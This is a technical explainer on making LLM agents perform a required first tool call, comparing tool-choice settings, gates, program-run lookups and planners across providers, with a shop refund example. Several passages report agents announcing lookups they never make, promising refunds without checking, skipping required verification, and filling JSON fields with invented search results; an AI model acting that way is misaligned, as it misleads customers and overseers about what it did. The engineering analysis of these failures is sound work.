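# Forcing an LLM agent's first tool call: tool-choice settings compared with prompt instructions

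## What are the ways to make an agent take a required first step?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database search or a payment function, and read the results in a loop until it has an answer. Many agent tasks have a required first step. A support agent should look up the customer's account before it promises anything, and a coding agent may have to write a plan before it edits files.

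Developers can use a prompt instruction or a software mechanism to make an agent take a required first step. A prompt instruction states the requirement in text that the model reads and may or may not follow. A mechanism in the software around the model either causes the step or blocks everything else, regardless of what the model would have chosen. The most direct mechanism is the tool-choice setting, a field in the request that can force the model to call a tool (a forced call). Models follow most instructions most of the time, so developers have to decide which requirements they can leave to a prompt instruction and which need a mechanism.

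### The agent loop

A model only generates text. The ordinary code around it sends requests to the model, runs the tools and controls what happens next. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, describes this division as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, the model determines when and how to call them, and the code carries them out.

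An online shop might have a customer-service agent with three tools. `look_up_account` takes an email address and returns the customer's orders and payments. `issue_refund` sends money back. `send_reply` delivers a message to the customer, who sees nothing else the model writes. The shop requires the agent to look up the account before doing anything else. The lookup is therefore a required call, meaning one the agent must make under the task's rules, whether or not anything forces it to.

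A customer, Maria, writes that the shop charged her twice for an order. She gives her email address and asks for the second payment back. The program's first request to the model contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, including the lookup rule), the three tool definitions, and Maria's message. The model can respond with plain text or with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here it should call `look_up_account` with Maria's email address.

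The program then runs the database query and sends a second request containing everything from the first, the model's tool call, and the returned record. The record shows one payment of $48 and a temporary hold of the same amount, which her bank has since released. The model chooses again and calls `send_reply` to explain that there was no second payment. Once the program confirms delivery, the model returns text without a tool call, and the loop ends. The cycle in OpenAI's *Function calling* follows the same pattern, and its example tools include account lookups and refunds.

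By default, both companies let the model choose between text and a tool call at every turn (the setting's value is "auto"). But the program composes every request and reads every response before acting on it, so it can intervene on each pass through the loop.

### A run that skips the lookup

Now suppose the model's first response to the same message is a call to `send_reply`, apologizing for the double charge and promising $48 back within a week. The call is well formed, and the program delivers it. The promise is a guess, which sounds plausible because customers who report a double charge are often right and replies to them often read like this. The shop now has to send Maria a correction. If the agent instead goes on to call `issue_refund`, the shop gives away $48.

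Agents can also announce a lookup without performing it. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of 20 models with simulated users, includes a conversation in which a customer wants to return a pair of boots and supplies a username and an email address. The agent, running on Muse Glimmer 30B, announces a lookup or a check in seven consecutive replies but never makes a call, and the customer gives up and leaves. Of that model's 1,452 customer-service conversations, 660 (45%) contained no tool call, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a model of similar size, had no such conversations. The benchmark required models to write tool calls as bracketed lines of text instead of using their built-in calling format, so the 45% may reflect that requirement more than the model's behavior in ordinary use. Still, developers evidently know about the problem. The prompt for a bank agent in *Governance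 at the Boundary* (2026) includes an instruction to make the tool call rather than describe it, and a warning that announcing a step does not advance the case.

### Five ways to secure the lookup

1. The developer can ask for the lookup in the prompt. The model decides whether to comply, and it may skip the call, postpone it, or write as though it had already made it.
2. The program can force the call, by setting the tool choice to `look_up_account` on the first request and returning it to "auto" afterwards. The program decides that the call comes and which tool it names, but the model still writes the arguments and may invent them. Anthropic also documents a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that rejects such requests with an error.
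3. The program can refuse every other call until a lookup has succeeded. Code that checks proposed calls in this way is a gate. The model decides when to look up the account, and may never get round to it.
4. The program can run the lookup itself and put Maria's record into the first request. The model has no say in the step, but the program needs to know whose account to fetch, and the model can still misread what it receives.
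5. A planning agent, meaning a separate model call or agent, can write the plan that the main agent carries out. Two models then share the decision. The planner may leave the lookup out, or the main agent may depart from the plan.

Having the program do the lookup is consistent with OpenAI's advice to developers, which is to move work from the model into code where possible. Under that advice, the program should fill in arguments it already has, such as Maria's account number if she has signed in, and developers should merge two functions that always run in sequence.

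Real systems combine these methods. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) built a simulated billing line for an electricity utility. The prompt instructs the agent to verify the caller, and the account tools block access until verification succeeds. Later calls use the verified account automatically, whatever identifier the model might have supplied. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) use something close to a planning agent. A second model tracks the conversation against a graph of the company's procedure and tells the main agent which step it has yet to complete. Their program also intercepts the first unauthorized change to an account in each turn, but if the agent ignores the guidance and immediately repeats the call, the change can go through.

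### Four requirements inside one rule

The instruction "Look up the account first" combines four requirements: the model must make the call, make it first, pass the right arguments, and use the result. A method can ensure one of these but not the others, and much confusion about forced calls comes from treating them as a single requirement.

Requiring a tool call guarantees a particular first step only if the setting names the tool. In OpenAI's *Using tool required for customer service* (2024), a demonstration with the older GPT-4 Turbo model, the agent had to call some tool in every response. It had two, one for fetching instructions and one for speaking to the customer. It told a customer whose shirt had gone missing that it had processed the refund, although it had no refund tool. (The prompt had invited it to make up values where it lacked access to a system, so it was partly following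 instructions.) The reply met the requirement because speaking to the customer counted as a tool call. In the shop, Maria's false promise also went out as a call, so it would meet a requirement to call any tool, and the setting has to name `look_up_account` to force the lookup.

A gate can block other actions until the lookup happens, but it cannot make the agent do the lookup. On the graded calls to Meyer and colleagues' billing line, agents obeyed the ban on account access before verification 99.0% of the time, but made the required account changes correctly only 54.8% of the time. The first figure makes the agents look somewhat better than they were, because a call also passes if the agent never verifies anyone, discloses nothing and uses no account tool. Kang and colleagues similarly distinguish forbidden actions from omitted procedure, and point out that a check on the final action finds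 an omission late, when the agent may already have given the customer wrong instructions.

The model can make the call on time but supply the wrong arguments. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that a model asked only "What's the weather?" might fill in New York as the location. Forcing a call can make this worse. In a notebook of examples, OpenAI asked GPT-5 for a weather report for Toronto while forcing a call to a multi-day forecast tool. The model requested five days, although nobody had mentioned a number of days and the system prompt told it not to make assumptions about such values. When the call wasn't forced, the model used the tool for current weather, which didn't require a number of days.

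An agent can look up exactly the details a customer gave and still get the wrong record. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took retail tasks from tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the first. The benchmark's lookup tool returns the first match without indicating that there are others. When the added customer came first in the data, 13 agents changed the wrong account, or used its payment method, in about a quarter of conversations. Two newer models did so in about one in five. These agents had looked up an account before acting, as a rule like the shop's requires. A different lookup tool, which required a street address and returned nothing until the address matched, prevented wrong-account changes by design as long as the customer was truthful. Agents completed 66.5%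 of tasks with it, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer to find.

A model can make the required call and then ignore the result. To test for this, *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool, and had the tool return a value that contradicted the one the model had probably memorized. If a model called the tool but answered with the memorized value, it had ignored the result. Seventeen models ignored the returned data on fewer than 6% of the questions, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model, did so on 30%. Scoring only the final answers would not distinguish these failures from skipped calls, which need a different remedy.

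Set against the five methods, the four requirements come out as follows.

| Method | The call happens | It happens first | Its arguments are right | The model uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Up to the model | Up to the model | Up to the model | Up to the model |
| Forced call to `look_up_account` | Yes, if the model accepts the setting | Yes | Up to the model | Up to the model |
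| Gate on all other calls | Only if the agent goes on to look | Yes, among tool calls | Up to the model, unless the code checks them | Up to the model |
| Program runs the lookup | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the program knows the customer | Up to the model |
| Planning agent | Up to both models | Up to both models | Up to the model | Up to the model |

The last column is the same in every row. Code can catch some cases where the agent ignored a result by comparing the proposed refund amount with the payments on record. It is much harder for code to check whether a sentence to Maria agrees with her account.

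### Obedience or mechanism

A prompt instruction lets the model skip a first step that turns out to be pointless, even if no one foresaw the exception in code. If Maria writes only to ask when the shop opens, a lookup adds nothing. Anthropic's guide advises against using tools where the model can answer without them, and notes that every call adds at least one extra round trip between program and model. A forced lookup would add that round trip to every question about opening hours, and if Maria had not given her email address, the model would have to make one up. A prompt instruction is also easy to adjust. Anthropic suggests "Use the tools to investigate before responding" as a mild wording, a firmer version that begins with "Always", and a third that lets the model decide.

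A model that can decide when an exception applies can also make exceptions the rules don't allow. In an example from *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark of support agents, the procedure requires verification first, but a customer doesn't have their customer ID at hand and asks whether they can move on to the next step. An agent running on GPT-4o with a fixed prompt says this is no problem and offers to check for an outage or explore upgrades.

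Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, give a general reason to prefer mechanisms to prompt instructions. A model samples each decision about what to do next from a probability distribution, so a rule in the prompt can make compliance more likely but can't guarantee it, whereas an `if` statement in a program runs the same way every time. They add that errors compound. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, an agent would complete 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time. Compounding matters less for a single first step, but at 99% reliability a shop with 10,000 conversations a day would still have about 100 skipped lookups daily. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a skipped lookup does.

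Qi and colleagues concede that open-ended work with no known structure may suit an agent that directs itself. They claim only that a developer who knows the structure should write it as a program. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* goes a little further, noting that some tasks may not need an agent at all.

The two sides disagree less about reliability than about whether a developer can state the rule without exceptions. "Never issue a refund without a lookup" has no exceptions that a shop would want a model to find for itself, and a gate on `issue_refund` would enforce it with little effect on customers who ask about opening hours. But that gate would not have stopped the promise to Maria, because the agent sent it through `send_reply`, the same tool it needs for harmless answers.

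## How does a tool-choice setting force a call, and what does it guarantee?

A tool-choice setting applies only to the model's reply to the request that contains it. The current guides from OpenAI, Anthropic (*Define tools*) and Google (*Function calling with the Gemini API*) describe the same four basic options under different names.

| Effect on the reply | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
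| The model chooses between text and tools | `auto` | `auto` | `auto` |
| At least one call, to any tool | `required` | `any` | `any` |
| A call to a named tool | type `function`, plus the name | type `tool`, plus the name | `any`, with a list of allowed tools that has one entry |
| No calls | `none` | `none` | `none` |

OpenAI's `required` and the other two companies' `any` mean the same thing. The shop's rule needs a named tool.

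OpenAI also has a list of allowed tools, which lets a program narrow the choice for each request without editing the tool definitions. Google adds a fifth value, `validated`. According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API*, it lets the model choose between text and a call, as `auto` does, but any call must fit the tool's schema (the description of its argument fields and their types). Some current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an error for either forcing value, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

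### From the setting to the call

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the server draws one. The blog post *Better models worse tools* explains that tool calls are also text generated this way, and that the server combines the conversation and the list of tools into one long prompt with special markers. The first few tokens of the reply therefore determine whether the model answers or calls a tool, and a provider that controls those tokens can force a call. Providers document two ways to do this.

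According to Anthropic, its API forces a call by prefilling the reply, which means writing the first tokens for the model. When a request sets `any` or a named tool, the server opens the reply as a tool call, and the model has to continue from there. With a named tool, the opening presumably includes the name. The model therefore can't write any text before the call, even if the prompt asks for an explanation first. Under `auto`, by contrast, Claude often says what it is going to check before making a call.

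The other way is constrained decoding, in which the server blocks every next token that would break the required format. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the guide to a widely used open-source program for running models, vLLM does this whenever a request requires some tool or names one. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The server turns the tool definitions into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings count as a valid call. In vLLM this takes several seconds or more the first time a program names a function, after which vLLM caches the result.
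2. The model computes a score for every possible next token, as it always does.
3. The server uses the grammar to work out which tokens may come next and masks the rest. AWS Neuron's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling*, which covers vLLM on Amazon's own chips, places this step before the draw.
4. The server draws from the remaining tokens and repeats the last two steps until the call is complete.

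If p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, the probability after masking is

```
p'(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)    if t is allowed
p'(t) = 0                                            otherwise
```

This follows from how models turn scores into probabilities. Each token's probability is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Masking sets a blocked token's score to minus infinity, which makes its exponential zero and removes it from the sum. The allowed tokens' probabilities then add up to one, and their ratios to one another stay the same.

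### A worked example

Suppose the shop removes `send_reply` and shows the model's plain text to the customer, which leaves two tools. Suppose also that each way of starting the reply is a single token. To use illustrative numbers, after Maria's message the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to plain text, 0.56 to `look_up_account` and 0.14 to `issue_refund`.

| Opening of the reply | `auto` | Some tool required | `look_up_account` named |
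|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| `look_up_account` | 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80 | 1 |
| `issue_refund` | 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20 | 0 |

Requiring a tool call makes the lookup more likely, but it also raises the chance of an immediate refund from 14% to 20%. The mask removes plain-text replies, including harmless ones such as a question about which order Maria means, and divides their probability among the tools in proportion to what each already had. For this shop, `required` might well be worse than no setting, since an unchecked refund does more harm than a reply sent before the lookup.

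The result also doesn't depend on how poorly the tools fit the request. If Maria had only asked when the shop opens, the model might have given a probability of 0.98 to plain text, 0.016 to the lookup and 0.004 to the refund. Requiring a tool would again give the lookup 0.80 and the refund 0.20. The program receives an ordinary-looking call in both cases, and nothing in the second call shows that the model would almost certainly have answered in text.

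Prefilling divides the probability among the tools in the same way if all tool calls share an opening marker. Once the server has written that marker, the model names the lookup with probability 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80.

Prefilling fixes only the opening of the call, while constrained decoding also constrains the arguments. Suppose the lookup takes one field, `email`, which must be a string. After the tool's name, the grammar allows only the characters that open the arguments and spell out the field name. Inside the quotation marks, it allows almost any character, and the model's own probabilities determine which address appears. vLLM's developers promise "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

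A host may also offer the setting without either mechanism. In the forum thread *Gpt-oss-120b ignoring tools*, a staff member at Groq, a company that runs open-weight models for developers, said that Groq could not force a model to call a tool. Its `required` setting was closer to "please call a tool", followed by a check that returned an error if the reply contained no call. Because of a bug, the gpt-oss models didn't trigger that error. In the reported case, the agent searched for an order, found nothing, and then made no further call, although the request required one. Groq may have changed this since. Because hosts may differ in whether the same setting guarantees a call, it is worth having the program check that the reply contains one.

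### Forcing only the first turn

A program that wants the lookup first, and a normal conversation afterwards, changes the setting after one reply:

```
messages = [system_prompt, customer_message]
choice   = named tool "look_up_account"

repeat:
    reply = ask_model(messages, tools, tool_choice = choice)
    add reply to messages
    if reply has no tool call:
        return reply.text
    for each call in reply:
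        add run(call) to messages
    choice = "auto"
```

The last line is easy to forget. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, and a forcing setting prevents that reply. While the setting stays on, the model looks up the account, receives the record, and has to call a tool again.

A developer posted an example of this with Qwen3 32B in *How does `tool_choice` effect vllm?*. The conversation already contained a question about the weather in Boston, a call to the weather tool, and its result, "sunny, 24°C". Without the setting, the model told the user the result. With `required`, it called the weather tool for Boston again. In *Infinite loop with "tool_choice": "required" or type*, a developer building a customer-support agent kept getting the same calls back, each with a new ID, whether the setting required any tool or a specific one. The program worked normally on `auto`.

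Agent frameworks, which run the loop for the developer, can reset the tool-choice setting automatically. OpenAI's Agents SDK returns it to `auto` after a tool call unless the developer turns the reset off. An exercise in OpAgentsOlympus, a collection of practice code for the SDK, turns the reset off, and according to the exercise, the agent then loops forever.

The program can also end the loop at the first tool result and use that result as the final answer. OpAgentsOlympus' *Forcing Tool Use* shows this as one option for a weather report. It suits a tool whose output a person can read as it stands, but Maria would receive a raw account record. Another option is to keep `required` on throughout and make replying to the customer a tool. In OpenAI's 2024 customer-service demonstration, when the agent calls `speak_to_user`, the code leaves the loop and waits for the customer's next message.

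The pseudocode has two weaknesses. First, it returns to `auto` after the lookup runs, even if the lookup found no one, so an agent that mistypes Maria's address can continue without her record. The program could wait for a successful lookup before returning to `auto`, but it would then need a limit on attempts, or it would loop forever when a customer has no account. Second, if the program restarts this loop for every message, it will force a lookup even when Maria writes only to say thank you, so it needs to keep track of whether it already has her record.

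### Well-formed arguments can still be wrong

Developers can have the provider enforce a tool's schema by marking the tool as strict. For Claude, Microsoft (2026) describes this as restricting generation with a grammar built from the schema, the same technique as above. Even occasional malformed outputs matter in large jobs. In Microsoft's example, a nightly job processes 400,000 documents, and a failure rate of 0.3% leaves 1,200 that somebody has to fix.

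Forcing a call and making its arguments fit the schema are separate guarantees, and providers combine them differently. Anthropic's `any` setting guarantees a call, and the developer adds strict mode to guarantee that the arguments fit the schema. vLLM applies the schema to every forced call, so its strict option matters only under `auto`, where the model otherwise writes freely and vLLM extracts any calls from the text. Google's `any` also ensures that calls fit the schema, according to the edition of *Function calling with the Gemini API* for the older interface.

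None of this guarantees that the arguments are true. An email address that the model invents for Maria fits the schema just as her real one does, and GPT-5's forced request for a five-day forecast was also well formed.

A stricter input format prevents some errors. OpenAI lets developers restrict a tool's input with a pattern, and its guide gives one for dates such as "August 7th 2025 at 10AM". The pattern accepts only real months and hours from 1 to 12, but it accepts any one or two digits for the day, so August 99th would be allowed. Developers could fix that with a better pattern, but they couldn't use any pattern to check whether the customer meant the 7th or the 8th.

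The shop has two fairly simple remedies. The program can search Maria's message for an email address and force the lookup only if it finds one, or the developer can let the model leave the field empty. OpenAI's strict mode requires the model to fill in every field, but a field may accept `null` (no value) as well as a string. If the forced lookup contained `null`, the program would ask Maria for her address. The model may still invent an address, but the format now lets it indicate that the address is missing.

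### The least unsuitable tool

When OpenAI introduced `required` in 2024, a developer asked on its forum whether the model would return an empty list if no tool suited the request. A member of OpenAI's staff replied that it would not (brianz-oai, in *New API feature*). The model has to pick the most relevant tool even if none really fits, and developers who want to allow the model to make no call should use `auto`. This would be expected from masking, because the allowed options always share the full probability.

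Forcing a call does less harm when one of the tools is harmless. *Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), a notebook of examples for Claude, sets up a text-message assistant with the setting `any` and two tools, one for texting the customer and one for fetching customer records. Anthropic has since rerun the notebook on the newer Claude Haiku 5.5. When a customer asks for help with an order, the assistant texts back to ask for a username. If a customer sends gibberish, it replies with a polite text saying that the message may have been a mistake. Once a customer supplies a username, it fetches the record.

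The assistant behaves sensibly here because the model can use the texting tool to send anything it would otherwise have written as plain text, including false promises like the one to Maria. Forcing the lookup tool by name removes that option, so the model can't ask for a missing address.

### Calls that nobody asked for

A forced call can also be accompanied by other tool calls. In another of Albert's examples, a program for rating the sentiment of tweets offers Claude two tools, one that prints positive, negative and neutral scores and a calculator that adds two numbers. The prompt is deliberately bare, containing only the tweet.

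In one tweet, the owner of four cats says they have adopted two more and asks readers to guess the total. Under `auto`, Claude ignores the sentiment tool and calls the calculator with 4 and 2. When the program sets tool choice to the sentiment tool, Claude calls it, with a positive score of 0.95, and then calls the calculator with 4 and 2 in the same reply. The setting added the sentiment call without removing the calculator call. This is consistent with prefilling, which fixes the start of a reply and leaves the rest to the model. Another tweet, about an incredible meal, produced only the sentiment call. These are single runs, so they show that extra calls can happen but not how often.

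Asking the model to make only one call does not reliably prevent it from making more. The prompt in OpenAI's customer-service demonstration told GPT-4 Turbo to call a tool only once per message, but at one point the agent spoke to the customer twice in a row. It asked whether to go ahead with a refund, then ended the conversation by thanking the customer for getting in touch, before the customer could answer. Both calls must have come in one reply, because the demonstration's code leaves the loop once the agent has spoken.

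Extra calls are more serious when one of them should depend on another's result. Suppose the shop forces `look_up_account` and the model adds `issue_refund` to the same reply. The model wrote both calls before the program ran either, so it chose the refund without seeing that Maria had paid only once, even though the lookup comes first in the list. A program that runs every call it receives, like the pseudocode above, would issue the refund.

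Anthropic and OpenAI each have a switch that limits a reply to one tool call. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* specifies that `disable_parallel_tool_use` produces exactly one call when combined with `any` or a named tool, and at most one with `auto`. The OpenAI equivalent is setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false. OpenAI also defines its named-function setting as exactly one call to that function, so that setting should rule out a companion refund without the switch. A developer who moves the same agent from OpenAI to Anthropic would need to add `disable_parallel_tool_use`.

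### Requiring one tool without excluding the others

OpenAI's definition creates the opposite problem for developers who want the model to make other calls alongside the forced one. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers discussed how to guarantee that a response includes a particular tool, such as one that updates the agent's plan, while leaving the model free to call others too. A reply confirmed that no such setting existed and called this a legitimate gap. `required` allows several calls but doesn't ensure that the particular tool is among them, while naming a function forces that call and rules out any others.

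The gap still appears to exist. OpenAI's current guide lists `auto`, `required`, a single named function, a list of allowed tools and `none`, and the list only limits what the model may call. Google's API names a tool through a list with one entry, which also excludes the others. But Anthropic's named-tool setting behaves as the developers in the thread wanted, at least on models that accept it, and the calculator call that spoiled the tweet example is an instance of that behavior.

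The workaround recommended in the thread is to require a call to some tool, check whether the reply includes the needed one, and if not, send another request that names it. This sometimes takes an extra request, and it guarantees that the call happens but not that it happens first. If the order matters, the program has to hold back the other calls until the missing one has run.

Another way is to split the work into separate requests. In the brianz-oai thread, a developer wanted an assistant to search a file and then call a function. When the tool-choice setting named the function, the assistant skipped the search, and when it was `required`, the outcome was unpredictable. Someone from OpenAI suggested running the file search by itself, then making a second run that requires a tool and offers the function.

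Google recommends a prompt instruction for getting Gemini to call a particular tool first. When developers ask Gemini to write structured notes before each tool call, it occasionally produces a malformed call. Google's preferred fix is to turn the notes into a tool named `update`, with fields for the plan and the next step, and to tell the model that it "MUST first call `update`" in every response. The model then calls `update` and the tool for the actual action in the same step. Nothing in the request forces it to make both calls, so it can still leave out the notes.

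If the required step is only to write something down, strict schemas are a firmer solution. The developer can add a mandatory `plan` field to every tool, so no call can fit its schema without a plan. This wouldn't work for the shop's lookup, which has to fetch information the model doesn't have yet. But the shop has little use for the missing setting anyway, since it wants the lookup to run alone and all other calls to be made after the record comes back.

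## What does forcing a call cost, and why do some models reject it?

Forcing a call can prevent an agent from reasoning, which means generating text to work through a problem before it answers or acts (Anthropic calls this thinking). Reasoning comes at the start of a reply, but when Anthropic's server forces a call by prefilling, it puts the beginning of the call there instead. According to Anthropic, on every Claude model that accepts forcing, a forced reply starts with the tool call and contains no thinking. Most of the company's newest models reject forcing.

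The conflict comes from prefilling, and other ways of forcing a call can avoid it. A server that uses constrained decoding could let the model reason freely and start blocking tokens only when the reasoning ends. OpenAI's and Google's current guides still list settings that force a call, and OpenAI's notebook of examples includes a forced call from GPT-5, a reasoning model. But an accepted request doesn't prove that the model reasoned first. Where a provider reports reasoning tokens separately, checking them can help show whether it did.

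### What the model skips

Albert's notebook on tweets reports token counts for Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without a forced call to the sentiment tool.

| Tweet | Tool choice | Thinking tokens | All output tokens | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An incredible meal | `auto` | 159 | 204 | Replied in text |
| An incredible meal | Sentiment tool named | 0 | 90 | Called the sentiment tool |
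| Four cats and two more | `auto` | 73 | 144 | Called the calculator |
| Four cats and two more | Sentiment tool named | 0 | 157 | Called both tools |

In both unforced runs, the model spent most of its thinking on whether to call a tool. For the meal tweet, it noted that the user hadn't asked for sentiment analysis and that the tool oddly took scores as its input, so it settled on a friendly reply. Forcing the call settles that in advance, so losing this thinking probably mattered little. The shop would also lose little if Maria gives one email address. But if she writes that she usually uses one address and may have ordered with another, the model has to work out which to use before it fills in the arguments.

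Anthropic states in its guide that "testing has shown that this should not reduce performance", but gives no figures. "This" may refer only to the missing explanation, because the sentence follows a warning that a forced reply can't include an explanation before the call, and the note about skipped thinking comes further down. Narrative, a data platform that runs models for its customers, warns that forcing can make a model stop reasoning and give "measurably worse answers", but it gives no figures either.

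The effect probably depends on what the arguments contain. A lookup needs one fact that is already in the conversation, but some developers use a tool to structure the answer itself, as with the sentiment tool. The model must then give its whole judgment in the arguments without working through it first. Developers could add a field for working notes before the scores. Anthropic warns, however, that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and suggests asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead.

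### Which Claude models accept forcing

Anthropic's rules have changed several times in little more than a year.

| Claude models | Forced calls |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 and 4.5 models, as of October 2025 | Accepted only with extended thinking off |
| Mythos Preview, as of July 2026 | Rejected |
| Fable 5 and Opus 5 | Accepted, but the call skips thinking |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Rejected |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Rejected |
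| Haiku 5.5 | Accepted, but the call skips thinking |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Rejected |

In 2025, extended thinking was an option that developers turned on, and Anthropic called forcing "incompatible" with it. A request for both returned an error, so developers had to choose one or the other for each request. Most newer models no longer offer that choice. An agent that forced its first call on Fable 5 gets an error on Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. The error message reproduced in Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that the tool-choice types "tool" and "any" "are not supported for this model".

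According to LiteLLM, a gateway that gives programs one interface to many providers' models, Fable 5.1 rejects forced calls because it always thinks and a forced call would skip the thinking. This is plausible but doesn't fit Fable 5, which also always thinks but accepts forced calls. A ban on developers prefilling replies doesn't explain the rejection either, because Fable 5 and Opus 5 have the same ban. Anthropic seems to decide model by model, so developers have to check the rule again with each upgrade.

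### What the substitutes restore

For models that reject forcing, Anthropic recommends leaving the setting on `auto`, naming the tool in the instruction, and marking the tool as strict. Developers who forced a tool call only to get JSON can request structured output instead, which makes the reply itself follow a schema.

| Method | Does it guarantee the call? | Do the arguments fit the schema? | Can the model reason first? |
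|---|---|---|---|
| Forced call on Claude | Yes | Only guaranteed with strict mode | No |
| `auto` and an instruction naming the tool | No | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| The same, with a strict tool | No | Yes, if the model makes the call | Yes |
| Structured output | No, it replaces the call | The reply fits its own schema | Yes |

None of the substitutes guarantees that the model will make the call. Structured output would work for the sentiment scores, where the program only needs three numbers, but it can't fetch Maria's record.

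Anthropic's firmest substitute for a forced call is a system message that the program adds in the middle of the conversation. The Anthropic migration guide gives an example similar to the shop's, in which an electronics store customer asks whether they can still return headphones after opening the box. After the customer's message, the program adds a system message stating that the application requires a call to `search_help_center` in this response, that the response must begin with the call, and that text alone is not enough. The system message specifies the tool and the order, as a forced call would, but it is still a prompt instruction.

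According to Anthropic, organizations that manage their own encryption keys can't use strict tools or structured output on Fable 5.2, so they have to validate tool-call arguments in their own code.

Offering only `look_up_account` on the first request and adding the other tools later doesn't force a call, because the model can still answer in text. On Fable 5.2, a program that changes the tool list and sends the model's earlier thinking back also gets an error by default, because that thinking is valid only with the tool list that preceded it. Anthropic advises keeping the list fixed for the whole session, so if the shop wants to hold back `issue_refund`, it has to do so in its own code.

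### Checking the reply and retrying

A program can recover the guarantee by checking each reply and forcing the call only when the model has skipped it. In a design document for a project called JP, Mertz proposes this for Claude models with extended thinking. JP already asked for the required tool in its system prompt, but the model occasionally ignored the request and answered in text. Under the proposal, the program then repeats the request with reasoning off and the real tool-choice setting on. Applied to the shop, it looks like this:

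```
reply = ask_model(messages, tools, tool_choice = "auto")

if reply has no call to look_up_account:
    discard reply
    reply = ask_model(messages, tools,
                      tool_choice = named tool "look_up_account",
                      reasoning = off)
```

The check has to happen before the program runs any call or shows any text to the customer, Maria. Otherwise, she may read a false promise before the program discards it.

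The retry adds few requests if the model usually complies. With a skip rate of 1%, the program would repeat the first request in one of every 100 runs, and the model would keep its reasoning in the other 99. Forcing the call on the retry would be more reliable than repeating the instruction, since whatever led the model to skip the lookup once may do so again.

This retry doesn't work with Fable 5.2, because developers can't turn its thinking off and it would reject forcing even if they could. The shop could send the second request to Haiku 5.5, which accepts it. Haiku can't read Fable 5.2's thinking, so the server drops it, but Fable 5.2 has done hardly any thinking at the first step of a conversation. Alternatively, the program could run the lookup itself, if it can find the address in Maria's message.

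### A required format can make tools unreachable

Requiring structured output can stop an agent from calling tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes an agent that analyzed inquiries from foreign buyers. It was supposed to search for information about the buyer and then answer in JSON, but it stopped searching when the JSON format was required.

The study tested seven models under three conditions, with the same prompt and five runs per condition. Six were open-weight models with 20 to 397 billion parameters, and the seventh was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

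| Condition | Open-weight models | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available, free format | Tool called in 100% of runs | Tool called in 100% of runs |
| Tools available, JSON schema required | Tool called in 0% of runs | Tool called in 100% of runs |
| No tools, JSON schema required | Valid JSON in 100% of runs, except 80% in one setup | Valid JSON in 100% of runs |

The models could call tools and could write JSON, but the open-weight ones never did both at once. Li and colleagues tried to restore the calls by cutting the schema to between one and three fields, demanding the call in the system prompt and in the user's message, setting tool choice to `required`, and fine-tuning a model on up to 6,000 examples. The tool-call rate stayed at 0%. They also inspected the raw output and ruled out that the server was failing to recognize calls the models had made.

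To find the cause, they traced a request through SGLang, a program for running open-weight models. SGLang enforces the schema with constrained decoding, which masks out any token that would break the schema. A JSON object has to open with a curly bracket, but Qwen models open a tool call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket. The mask sets the probability of a tool call to zero at the first token, even if the model had given it 0.99. Fine-tuning can't help, because it only changes the model's scores, which the mask overrides.

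Li and colleagues write that the angle bracket never fits the JSON grammar. JSON does allow one inside quoted text, but there it would be part of an answer rather than the start of a tool call. It is more surprising that `required` failed, because vLLM normally enforces that setting with its own grammar. Apparently the grammar for the answer took precedence.

The open-weight models still returned answers. GPT-OSS-20B tended to leave the important fields empty. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B filled in a buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", and some replies set a field named `need_search` to true even though no search took place. All of these replies can pass a format check. If the shop required a JSON reply with a `refund_amount` field, the model could put 48 in it without looking at Maria's account.

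Li and colleagues also suggest that models may prioritize satisfying the schema over taking action. As they acknowledge, their experiments can't test this. The mask prevents a call whichever the model prioritizes, and that is enough to explain the zeros.

The main comparison repeats a single prompt, so the split between 100% and 0% is weak evidence about other tasks. More than 200 further queries to one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, covered different companies and markets, and none produced a call. The detailed trace covers SGLang and the Qwen format. The same model failed in the same way on vLLM, but the other models may have failed for somewhat different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini's results show that the conflict is avoidable. OpenAI may enforce its formats differently, or use a grammar that permits either a tool call or a JSON answer.

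Their remedy is to split the work into two passes. In the first, the model has its tools and no required format. In the second, the program removes the tools, adds the tool results to the conversation and requires the schema. In their own system, this raised the share of sessions with a tool call from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls per session, and all the replies were still valid JSON. They counted a session as successful if it had both a tool call and valid JSON, so a session could succeed with a wrong answer. The second pass adds a model request that has to include the original question and everything the tools returned.

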